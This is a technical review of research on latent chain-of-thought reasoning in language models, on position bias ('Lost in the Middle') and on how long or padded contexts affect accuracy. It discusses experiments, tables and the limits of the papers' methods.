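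The collapse with zeros therefore can't come from lost content, since random vectors contain no more information about the board than zeros do. This also matters when interpreting other experiments that use zeros.

The chess model also needed its latent thoughts less than a model that reasons entirely in them would. It still wrote the other three parts of its explanation in words before choosing a move, and could have done the useful reasoning there. It matched a chess engine's preferred move only about 10 per cent of the time at every stage of training, so the results are mostly about following the rules. Latent thoughts might matter more in a model that could plan ahead. Kshirsagar trained only one model at each stage.

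### Arithmetic gives a different result

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with both Coconut and CODI, using six latent thoughts. They stopped each model after zero to five thoughts to find when its answer first matched the one it gave after all six, and when it stopped changing. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models rarely needed any latent thoughts to reach their final answer, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps. On GSM8K, every latent model needed at least some of its thoughts, though its answer often stopped changing before it had used them all.

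On ProsQA, latent models still beat models trained to answer directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspected that the training data explained this, because the direct-answer models had never seen worked solutions. They trained twelve models that could each answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts, so all three modes shared the same training. On both logic datasets, Coconut's latent mode did no better than its direct mode, and CODI's two modes were within 0.4 points of each other. Training on worked solutions had improved the models' weights, and using latent thoughts to answer added almost nothing.

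On GSM8K, the latent thoughts contain recognisable working. One problem asks how long Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The most likely token was 30 at one latent position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last, matching the two products and their sum. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for such sequences automatically, counting a number as present if it was among the ten most likely tokens. When they also allowed numbers taken from the question, they found a complete correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. They found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2 to 8 per cent of the time.

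They then edited numbers in the question and checked whether the numbers in the thoughts changed to match. For GPT-2 with Coconut, they could verify a full chain of steps in 67 per cent of correct answers when they required all three edits to each step to succeed, and in 93 per cent when they required only one. The thoughts clearly depend on the question, but a more direct test of whether the answer depends on the thoughts would be to change Carmen's 30 to 60 inside the latent thought and see whether the answer became 100.

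In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six latent thoughts to zero, let the model compute the rest as usual, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several of their Coconut and CODI models changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the rate was mostly below 10 per cent. The effect also depended on which thought they removed, and was often largest in the middle of the sequence.

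Replacing thoughts with zeros may exaggerate these rates, as the chess results suggest. Removing only one thought may understate them, because the model can rebuild it from the question and the other thoughts. Neither problem easily explains why arithmetic was more sensitive than everyday knowledge under the same treatment. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar contrast when they added random noise to the hidden states of a GPT-2 Coconut model. Accuracy on GSM8K began to fall with even a little noise, while accuracy on ProsQA was much more stable.

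Kshirsagar describes another case from mathematics, a model called Switch that also feeds hidden states back as inputs. Random vectors of the usual size lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent step lowered it by 19. Its developers tested only problems the model had already solved with latent reasoning, so accuracy started at 100 per cent and could only fall. The true effect is probably smaller, but it still contrasts with chess, where random vectors did no measurable harm.

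Li, Bai and colleagues also set one thought to zero, asked for the answer at each later step, and measured how much the model's predictions had shifted. In written reasoning, the change mostly affected the next step. In latent reasoning, the largest effect often came several steps later, and in Coconut, changing an early thought often affected the last step most. Appending makes this possible because the last step can read the first thought directly from the cache. However, the measure may overstate these long-range effects, since the answer is easier to read after later steps and so has more room to shift.

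### Can one thought hold several paths?

Comparing latent reasoning to breadth-first search relies on superposition, the idea that one latent thought can hold several candidate next steps at once. Hao and colleagues found competing candidates by making the model switch from latent thoughts to text partway through and looking at the probabilities of the categories it might name next.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, used the logit lens to read the latent thoughts without asking the model to write anything. In a fine-tuned GPT-2 Coconut model, the final answer was the leading category at every step. In a model trained on written reasoning, each intermediate category led in turn, as expected, and the final answer came last. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that Coconut finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it through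 the latent thoughts.

The two findings are compatible. Coconut's training teaches the model to continue a written solution after any number of latent thoughts, so when researchers make it write, it can produce plausible next steps even if it already has the answer. Chen and colleagues observed that support spreads outward through the puzzle, which is harder to explain by copying alone, but the model could also run a search that its answer doesn't depend on.

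Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether the models need the latent thoughts by removing them all. They compared the fine-tuned models with small transformers trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | With latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.3 |
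| SmolLM2 360M, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The models trained from scratch do depend on their thoughts. Part of the drop in accuracy without them may come from the training format, which taught these models to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, such a model may name an early category instead of the final one. The thoughts also gave most of the probability to the correct next category and some to its neighbours, as superposition predicts, but this spread could also be simple uncertainty about which neighbour is right. To show a parallel search, researchers would have to erase one candidate from a thought and find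 that later steps could no longer reach it.

Width mattered more than depth in these small models. With about 15 million parameters arranged in 2 wide layers, accuracy was 96.0 per cent with latent thoughts and 30.9 without. With the same number of parameters in 12 narrow layers, accuracy was 72.4 per cent with them and 70.0 without, so the narrow model hardly used its thoughts. A narrow vector may not be able to hold several candidates.

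Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think ordinary pretraining discourages superposition because it rewards a model for settling on one next word. They tested this in Pythia 1B, a small open language model, by feeding it equal mixtures of several word embeddings. Its final layers narrowed the mixture to a few likely tokens, whereas a copy with random weights did not. The narrowing developed gradually during pretraining.

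The answer also depends on how researchers read the vectors. Li, Bai and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that a model had answered both ways across repeated runs. One answer was far ahead from the first latent step when they scored "yes" and "no" in the model's normal answer format. But when they read each thought separately with a different prompt, both answers kept noticeable support until a drop at the last step. A thought may therefore retain information about an alternative that the model is already unlikely to choose.

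### What latent steps could compute in principle

Xu and Sato compare the two forms of reasoning by treating a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. They prove that written reasoning can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of calculations, and that latent reasoning can do it in a number proportional to the number of rounds. The saving requires a larger model, because one vector has to hold all the results of a round.

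Written reasoning has a different advantage, because it involves random choices and latent steps don't. The model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it can run randomised methods, such as estimating how many solutions a problem has by testing random samples. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can approximate quantities that latent reasoning can't, assuming that some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones.

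These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Xu and Sato ran their experiments on looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut. With four loops, the model solved 99.4 per cent of a set of arithmetic expressions, while written reasoning solved 82.5 per cent with 64 steps. Looped transformers overwrite their states, so this doesn't show that a growing list of latent thoughts would do as well.

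Zou and colleagues argue that latent reasoning has to trade precision against exploration. They measure a model's certainty by the probability p of its most likely token. The gap between the scores of its top two tokens is at least log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 when p is 0.99 but only 0.4 when p is 0.6. If the gap is large, a small error in the hidden state doesn't change which token the model writes, and the next step starts from that token without the error. High certainty therefore protects exact calculation, but it leaves little probability for other paths. Latent thoughts preserve more of these paths, but they also pass their small errors on to later steps.

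The probability argument is sound, but the evidence that it explains Coconut's results is weak. Zou and colleagues point to Coconut's high score on ProsQA and low score on GSM8K. But models get nearly the same ProsQA score without latent thoughts, and Wei and colleagues got Coconut to outscore written reasoning on GSM8K by changing only its training. Zou and colleagues also found that the top token's probability stayed below 0.6 on ProsQA, and took this as a sign of exploration. They measured probability across the whole vocabulary, whereas Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared only the categories in the puzzle. One category can be much more probable than the others even if much of the total probability goes to unrelated tokens.

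Their proof that errors build up also simplifies how Coconut works. It assumes that each thought depends only on the one before:

hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁)

Suppose each step adds fresh noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, and f multiplies existing errors by L. After M steps, the expected squared error is

dσ² (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

With L = 1.1, this is about 10 times the error of a single step after 6 steps and 96 times after 16. With L = 0.9, it is 3.8 times after 6 steps and 5.1 times after 16, and it never exceeds 5.3 times. Whether errors keep growing or level off depends on L. Zou and colleagues state the formula as an exact value, but they define L as the most that f can stretch an error, so the formula gives an upper limit even in their simplified model.

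In Coconut, each new thought depends on the question and all the earlier thoughts. Even if the second thought in the recruitment problem is badly distorted, the third step can read the 8 in the first thought or recompute it from the 3 and the 5 in the question, which could stop an error from growing. But if the first thought wrongly holds a 9, the third step can read that directly too, so an early error has more ways to reach the answer than the formula accounts for. The proof therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how much error builds up in Coconut.

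## What did "Lost in the Middle" find, and why does position matter?

A result that stays in the context can help a later step only if the model can find it. "Lost in the Middle" (2023) found that language models answered questions best when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it came in the middle. A weaker version of this pattern remains in newer small models, though a different prompt or different training data can almost remove it. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether it also affects a model reading its own reasoning.

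### Moving one passage

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave a model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and a search system supplied the rest, which were relevant to the question but lacked the answer. The researchers then varied the answer passage's position in the list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

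| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied most with the answer's position, falling 22 points when the answer moved from first to tenth place. With the answer in tenth place, it did slightly worse than with no passages at all. For Claude 1.3 and MPT, the gap between the best and worst positions was only 4 to 5 points, and LongChat gained little from having the answer at the end. Even with the answer in its best position, every model scored well below its result with the answer passage alone, so the other passages reduced accuracy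 wherever the answer was.

GPT-4 was more accurate on a sample of 500 questions, but its curve had the same shape. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude with higher context limits scored almost the same as the ordinary ones at every position. To test whether models had learned to favor the top search result, Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, but the curve remained.

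A second task needed no understanding of the text. Each model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, but the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent accuracy at its worst position with 300 pairs. It became perfect when the researchers put the given identifier before the list as well as after it. These models process text from left to right, so a request that comes only at the end can't affect how they process the pairs. But putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages made little difference, so this explains only part of the problem.

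### Why the start and the end might do better

One proposed cause is the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that this rule favours the start even in a network with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so each position attends about equally to every position the mask allows. The first position attends only to itself, the second averages the first two, and so on.

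With four tokens, position 4 contains a quarter of each token after one layer. In the second layer, it averages four vectors that are already averages. Token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 52 per cent

Token 4 appears only in the last vector, and its share falls to 6 per cent. More layers strengthen the effect, because early tokens can reach the final position by many more routes.

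Averaging alone would leave the last token with almost no influence. Transformers avoid this through residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. Chowdhury represents one layer as

N = (1 − α)I + αM

where M does the averaging, I leaves each vector as it was, and α sets the mixture. The last row of the table uses α = 1/2.

| Percentage of position 4 that comes from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
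|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Three layers | 72 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Three layers with residual connections | 38 | 22 | 16 | 24 |

The last row is already U-shaped, and the network hasn't learned anything yet.

Chowdhury describes the middle of a long context as a dead zone whose influence shrinks factorially with depth. That holds for averaging alone, where a token a fraction x of the way through the context has influence (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)! after H layers. With 24 layers, the divisor is about 2.6 × 10²². Residual connections let information skip most of the averaging, so the actual difference between positions is far smaller. In an untrained copy of Qwen2 0.5B, which has 24 layers, Chowdhury measured how much a slight change to each input token altered the final hidden state. The most influential positions had about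 100 times the effect of the least influential.

Many models represent word order with rotary positional encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This tends to favour nearby tokens, so researchers have often blamed it for the advantage of tokens near the end of the context. When Chowdhury removed it from the untrained network, the curve hardly changed, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. Trained queries and keys aren't random, so rotary encoding could still contribute to the bias in a finished model.

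Training data can also produce the curve. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same short title, reports that models trained on tasks requiring information from far back learned to favour the start, while models trained on tasks that relied more on recent information learned to favour the end. Training on both produced the U-shape. On this account, the bias is a reasonable adaptation to what models usually have to look up.

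Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that architecture alone doesn't determine how performance varies with position. The smallest Llama 2 model did better only when the relevant information was near the end of the context, while the two larger ones did better when it was near either end, although all three have causal masks and residual connections. Further training on instructions narrowed the gap between MPT-30B's best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4.

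The advantage of the start may have a cause other than the attention sink, the large share of attention that many heads give to the first token whatever it contains. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained four kinds of model with about a million parameters each. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, and position bias rose and fell independently of the sink. Models this small may behave differently from large ones, but the result is a reason to measure the sink and position bias separately.

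### From an untrained network to a trained one

A model that starts training with a bias against the middle may still learn to read it, but has to overcome the bias to do so. In the trained version of Qwen2 0.5B, Chowdhury found that the ratio between the most and least influential positions had risen to about 1,000, so ordinary training had not flattened the curve. But training had also produced sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, which shows that the model had learned to pick out particular positions in the middle.

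Influence is also different from accuracy, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that the bias directly measures how well a model retrieves facts or that it can't be overcome. A ratio of 100 isn't necessarily overwhelming, because raising one position's score by 4.6 in the attention formula multiplies its weight relative to the others by 100.

The theory explains the start of the curve better than the end. In the untrained network, residual connections give the extra influence only to the last token. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the last tokens belonged to the question, so this can't explain why models used the last passage better than the middle ones. After training, the favoured region covered the final 10 to 15 per cent of tokens, enough to include a passage just before the question, so at least that part of the end's advantage is learned.

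A trained model can give extra attention to a relevant passage in the middle and still fail to use it. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, 20 passages at a time. Passages at both ends got more attention, even after shuffling. But at any one position, a relevant passage tended to get more attention than an irrelevant one. The researchers modelled attention as relevance plus a bonus for position. They estimated the bonus by putting the same dummy passage at each position and measuring the attention it received.

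When the answer was in the middle, subtracting this bonus placed the relevant passage among the top three by attention 68.3 per cent of the time, up from 20.5 per cent. Applying the same correction while the model wrote its answers improved accuracy by up to 15 points. Much of the loss in these models therefore came from how they weighted information they had already identified as relevant.

### When the evidence is in several places

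Reasoning usually needs more than one earlier result, as the last line of the recruitment problem does. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) studied a similar case in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, using questions that required two, three or four of 20 passages.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MPT model generally did better when the needed passages were next to each other than when irrelevant ones separated them. Accuracy also depended on how far the needed passages were from the start or end of the input. Two passages can occupy 190 pairs of positions and four can occupy 4,845 combinations, but cost limited the tests to about nine arrangements for each type of question. Spreading passages out also changes their positions, so with so few arrangements it is hard to separate the effect of the distance between them from the effect of position.

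Asking these two models to reason step by step usually improved their answers but did not remove the differences between positions. Summarizing every passage flattened the curve but also lowered the models' overall accuracy, probably because the summaries left out facts needed to answer the questions.

### How much of the curve remains

*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) repeated the ten-passage version of the original test with 800 of its questions. In three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was 4 to 8 points higher with the answer at the start than in the middle, so the effect clearly persists. The gap for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 was almost 16 points, but comparing different models doesn't measure progress within one family.

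The effect of position is also easy to change. On 200 questions, a different prompt template reduced an older transformer's advantage at the start from 7 points to half a point. Behera and colleagues also tested state-space models, which carry a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. Two of these had an advantage only at the end. Writing the question both before and after the passages gave a state-space model a 10-point advantage at the start, so that advantage doesn't depend on attention alone.

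Suitable training can reduce the effect of position further. *LongCrafter* (2026) describes training examples designed to make models find evidence by its content. Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on them, then placed the evidence at five positions among 20 documents. Both models found it almost perfectly at every position. Versions trained on other data got steadily worse as the evidence moved later, rather than showing a U-shape, and one fell to about 40 per cent. These results are further evidence that training can change how position affects accuracy, even when the architecture stays the same.

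The bias may matter less in ordinary search applications than in these controlled tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites 2025 work by Cuconasu and colleagues that found only a marginal effect in practical settings, where position affects misleading passages as well as useful ones.

None of these results shows how much of the curve remains in the largest current models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens, but Rizwan and colleagues note that its technical report gives benchmark scores without the measurements needed to separate position bias from other failures.

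### Does the same thing happen to a model's own reasoning?

Suppose a model writes the 8 from the recruitment problem as token 500 of a much longer calculation. The 8 is near the end of the context at 600 tokens and in the middle at 1,000. At 10,000 tokens, it is within the first 5 per cent, which might seem like a good position again.

The advantage of being at the start may not extend to a model's early conclusions. In Liu and colleagues' test with 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 73.4 per cent with the answer in first place to 55.1 per cent with it in fifth place, only about 15 per cent of the way through. In a reasoning trace, early conclusions come after the prompt, so they could lack the advantage of either the start or the end. However, a reasoning model can restate a result when it needs it, which brings the result back to the end, whereas a supplied document stays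 where it is.

No one appears to have published a test of how accuracy changes when a necessary result is moved to different positions in a long reasoning trace. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, called it an open question whether position bias affects long reasoning. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, still described retrieval from a model's own earlier output as underexplored.

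The closest evidence comes from *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026). When models wrote their final answers, their attention peaked at the beginning and end of the reasoning. The researchers then took traces that a 32-billion-parameter model had written for 100 difficult science questions, cut a section from the beginning, middle or end, and had the model answer again. Cutting the middle changed the wording of the answer least.

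This looks like the 2023 curve, but Hwang and colleagues suspect that the middle was redundant, not that the model couldn't use it. In one set of traces they classified, conclusions made up 30 per cent of the last steps but 2 per cent of the middle steps, which contained more deductions and abandoned attempts. If the end already restates the useful results, a model loses little by ignoring the middle. Hwang and colleagues also compared the wording of the answers rather than their accuracy, so an answer could count as changed when only its style differed.

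Two other experiments show that early steps have a large effect, but neither tests whether a model can read information from the middle of its context. Liao and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model a nearly complete solution as its first step. Accuracy was 94.8 per cent when the solution was right and 28.5 per cent when they changed the number the solution reached. They didn't put the same error later in the reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether the error's position caused the drop. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered reasoning traces at five points and found that early changes hurt more. However, they removed everything after the altered step before letting the model continue, so that step was always at the end of the context.

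There is better evidence that models underuse earlier steps in general. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined attention weights with a measure of how much each weight affected the next token. In traces that led to wrong answers, the early layers relied mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and the final answer drew mainly on itself and the last few steps. They then made the model keep a minimum share of its attention on earlier material and carried a summary vector from each step into the next. This raised accuracy in all the models they tested. During reasoning, though, the protected material can be the question instead of earlier conclusions, so the gain may come partly from attending more to the question. The pattern also showed an advantage only for recent text, with no separate advantage for the start of the reasoning.

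Reasoning can also make it harder for a model to retrieve facts from its prompt. Whitecross and Rahimi put a large table of keys and values in the prompt, then either named the key or made the model solve a math problem to find it. All five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were worse at retrieving the value after doing the math, although they usually solved the problem correctly. The reasoning left the table further from the end of the context, but it also added text that could interfere with copying, so position is only one possible cause.

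A long record of a model's own reasoning can still be essential. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), the open model gpt-oss worked through MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. It could keep track when its reasoning stayed in the context, but when researchers removed the reasoning, it usually failed within the first 24 calls. MD5 mostly needs the latest values, which are near the end of the record, so this success doesn't show that the model could recover a result from the middle.

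## Does a longer context hurt even when the model finds what it needs?

It can. Adding only irrelevant text has made models get problems wrong that they could still repeat word for word. It is less clear that the number of tokens is the cause. In a lookup task, 32,000 tokens of unrelated text did not hurt a small model's performance, but a few statements that contradicted the relevant one made the model fail. The best current models look up facts almost perfectly in contexts of up to a million tokens, but have more trouble when they must follow a chain of facts.

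### Padding a problem with irrelevant text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the facts and the question in short problems. The facts came first, where models seem to read best, judging by the U-shaped curve. One task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The other tasks came from GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval (short programming exercises).

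To check that a model could find the facts, Du and colleagues asked it in a separate run to recite the problem, and accepted only exact copies. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent. Across all their experiments, the researchers reported losses of 13.9 to 85 per cent.

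A model that can recite a problem when asked may still misread it while solving it. To add three variables out of 50, the model has to look up each value while calculating, and it may pick a wrong one even if it could copy out the whole list. The "perfect retrieval" in the title refers to the recitation test, so some of the losses could still come from faulty lookups during the calculation.

The essays might also have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then said a few lines later that it didn't have the value of x2. Llama's accuracy on the sums dropped by 48 per cent with 30,000 spaces, and Mistral 7B, another open model, had a 30 per cent drop on GSM8K. The researchers then moved the facts next to the question and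 put all the spaces in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral, so the distance between facts and question can't explain the whole drop.

The spaces generally hurt three larger commercial models much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right, and with 30,000 spaces their scores on the other tasks fell by up to 7 points or rose by up to 6. A Claude model lost 5 to 6 points on GSM8K and HumanEval but fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent on MMLU. That is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably refused many questions or answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Claude's figures for the sums are identical to its HumanEval figures at every length, which looks like a copying error.

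### Hiding the padding from the model

A model can still attend to spaces, so in their strictest test Du and colleagues blocked attention to the padding. Llama and Mistral could then read only the facts and the question, as in the short problem, but the position numbers still counted the hidden tokens. If the facts ended at position 100, the question might begin at position 30,101. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

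| Model and task | No padding | 7,500 hidden tokens | 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64.5 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 53.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

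Du and colleagues took this as evidence that length alone does harm, because nothing was left to distract the model. But hiding the tokens seems to have done some of the damage. In their data, Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with hidden tokens and only 19.4 with visible spaces. If length were the only problem, hiding the tokens should not have increased the loss, since hidden tokens can't take attention away from anything.

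### When the padding stays visible

Liu (2026) tested this directly with a simpler task in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu surrounded the statement with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, then compared performance with this text visible and with it hidden, using Du and colleagues' method.

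At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 per cent of the time when the filler was visible to it, and 48 to 54 per cent when the filler was hidden. The statement and the question were at the same positions in both cases, so a large distance between them was harmless as long as readable text filled it. Liu attributes the drop to training, which never includes gaps of thousands of empty positions. Hiding the filler did much less damage to the smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B.

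Liu tested the other four models with up to 4,000 tokens of visible filler, which also barely lowered accuracy in three of them. The fourth, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 91 per cent accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

Liu then filled the same positions with statements in the same format as the relevant one, which gave codes to nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The amount of padding hadn't increased, so its content must have caused the drop.

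### How a few similar items can outweigh thousands of others

The attention formula predicts this difference. If the relevant item has score s\* and every other item j has score sⱼ, the relevant item's share of the weight is

a\* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Suppose the relevant item scores 8, so it contributes exp(8), or 2,981, to the total. A neutral token that scores −5 contributes only 0.0067, while a near-copy of the relevant item that scores 7.5 contributes 1,808.

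| Other items in the context | Their total contribution | Share left for the relevant item |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 neutral tokens scoring −5 | 216 | 93% |
| Five near-copies scoring 7.5 | 9,040 | 25% |
| Both | 9,256 | 24% |

One near-copy takes as much weight as about 268,000 neutral tokens. Adding all 32,000 neutral tokens to a context that already contains the five near-copies lowers the relevant item's share by less than one percentage point.

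The result depends on how low the neutral tokens score. If they scored 0, as in the first example of dilution, the relevant item would keep less than 9 per cent of the weight against 32,000 of them. Real scores also vary, so a longer text is more likely to contain tokens that score highly by accident. Liu cites a model of this by Ghaffari and colleagues, in which the relevant item's lead has to grow in proportion to the square root of log N, where N is the number of distracting items. Going from a thousand such items to a million would require a lead only about 1.4 times as large.

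To test whether attention behaved this way, Liu picked the eight attention heads that focused most on the relevant statement in a short context, then measured the share of their attention it received in each longer context. Across 126,473 trials with five models, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much the models lost, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the logarithm of the context's length. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

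This correlation doesn't show that lost attention caused the errors, because Liu didn't intervene on the attention weights. When no statement gave the river a second code, the share explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variation. The share therefore mostly distinguishes contexts with a contradiction from those without one.

### How much of the loss comes from ambiguity?

Contradictions did most of the harm in Liu's experiment. Statements about other nouns did little harm, at least up to 2,048 tokens; every longer context also contained contradictions. Losses rose sharply when another statement gave the river a different code. But nothing in the context showed which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess.

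Liu measured loss in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct answer's probability falls, so a loss of 0.69 nats means the probability has halved. The table compares Qwen2.5 1.5B's losses at 2,048 tokens with those of an ideal reader that divides its confidence equally among all the codes given for the river.

| Contradicting statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
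| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Loss of the ideal reader | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

The model did worse than the ideal reader, but a model that confidently picks one of two codes and is wrong half the time also loses more than 0.69 nats on average. At 32,000 tokens, where each context contained about 50 contradictions, the ideal reader would lose about 3.9 nats, and the model's median loss was 4.76. Much of the collapse therefore happened because the question had no single right answer, so it is weaker evidence about attention than it appears from the headline figures.

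Liu cites earlier work that gives better evidence that similar items interfere with each other, because the task gave the model a way to tell which item was right. A key received a series of new values, and the model had to report the latest. Older values interfered with the newest, and accuracy fell towards zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates.

### What remains of the case against length

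Liu's comparison removes the main support for the claim that length does harm even without distraction. Hiding tokens impaired a lookup that was unaffected when the same tokens were visible, so the losses in Du and colleagues' strictest test can't be used to measure the effect of length. The losses are still real, since accuracy also fell by 11 to 18 points when Liu repeated the test on MMLU with two other models and 30,000 hidden tokens.

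It remains possible that part of this MMLU loss does come from length. Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, with Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Padding, 4,096 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| The same text, hidden | 53.9 |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0 |

Making the text visible removed about two-thirds of the loss from hiding it. Whether the same would happen at 30,000 tokens is unknown.

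The last row confirms another of Du and colleagues' findings, that spaces hurt, but it also weakens their interpretation. They chose spaces as the least distracting padding available. Here spaces lowered the score by 23 points and neutral text of the same length lowered it by less than two, so most of the damage must come from something particular to spaces. A model may handle thousands of blanks in a row badly because they are rare in ordinary writing. The same doubt applies to the test that put the facts next to the question, since its padding was also spaces.

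That leaves the essays as the best evidence that a long context harms reasoning. They are ordinary visible prose, with no artificial gap in the positions, and they neither contradict the problem nor look much like it, yet Llama answered far fewer questions correctly when they were added. Liu's results don't explain this, because looking up a code takes one step, whereas these problems also require the model to use what it finds. The sums may be especially fragile because the 50 variables already compete for the model's attention, so a small loss of attention could make it use the wrong value. Essays could also distract a model in ways that random words don't, and a model may write out fewer steps when its context is long.

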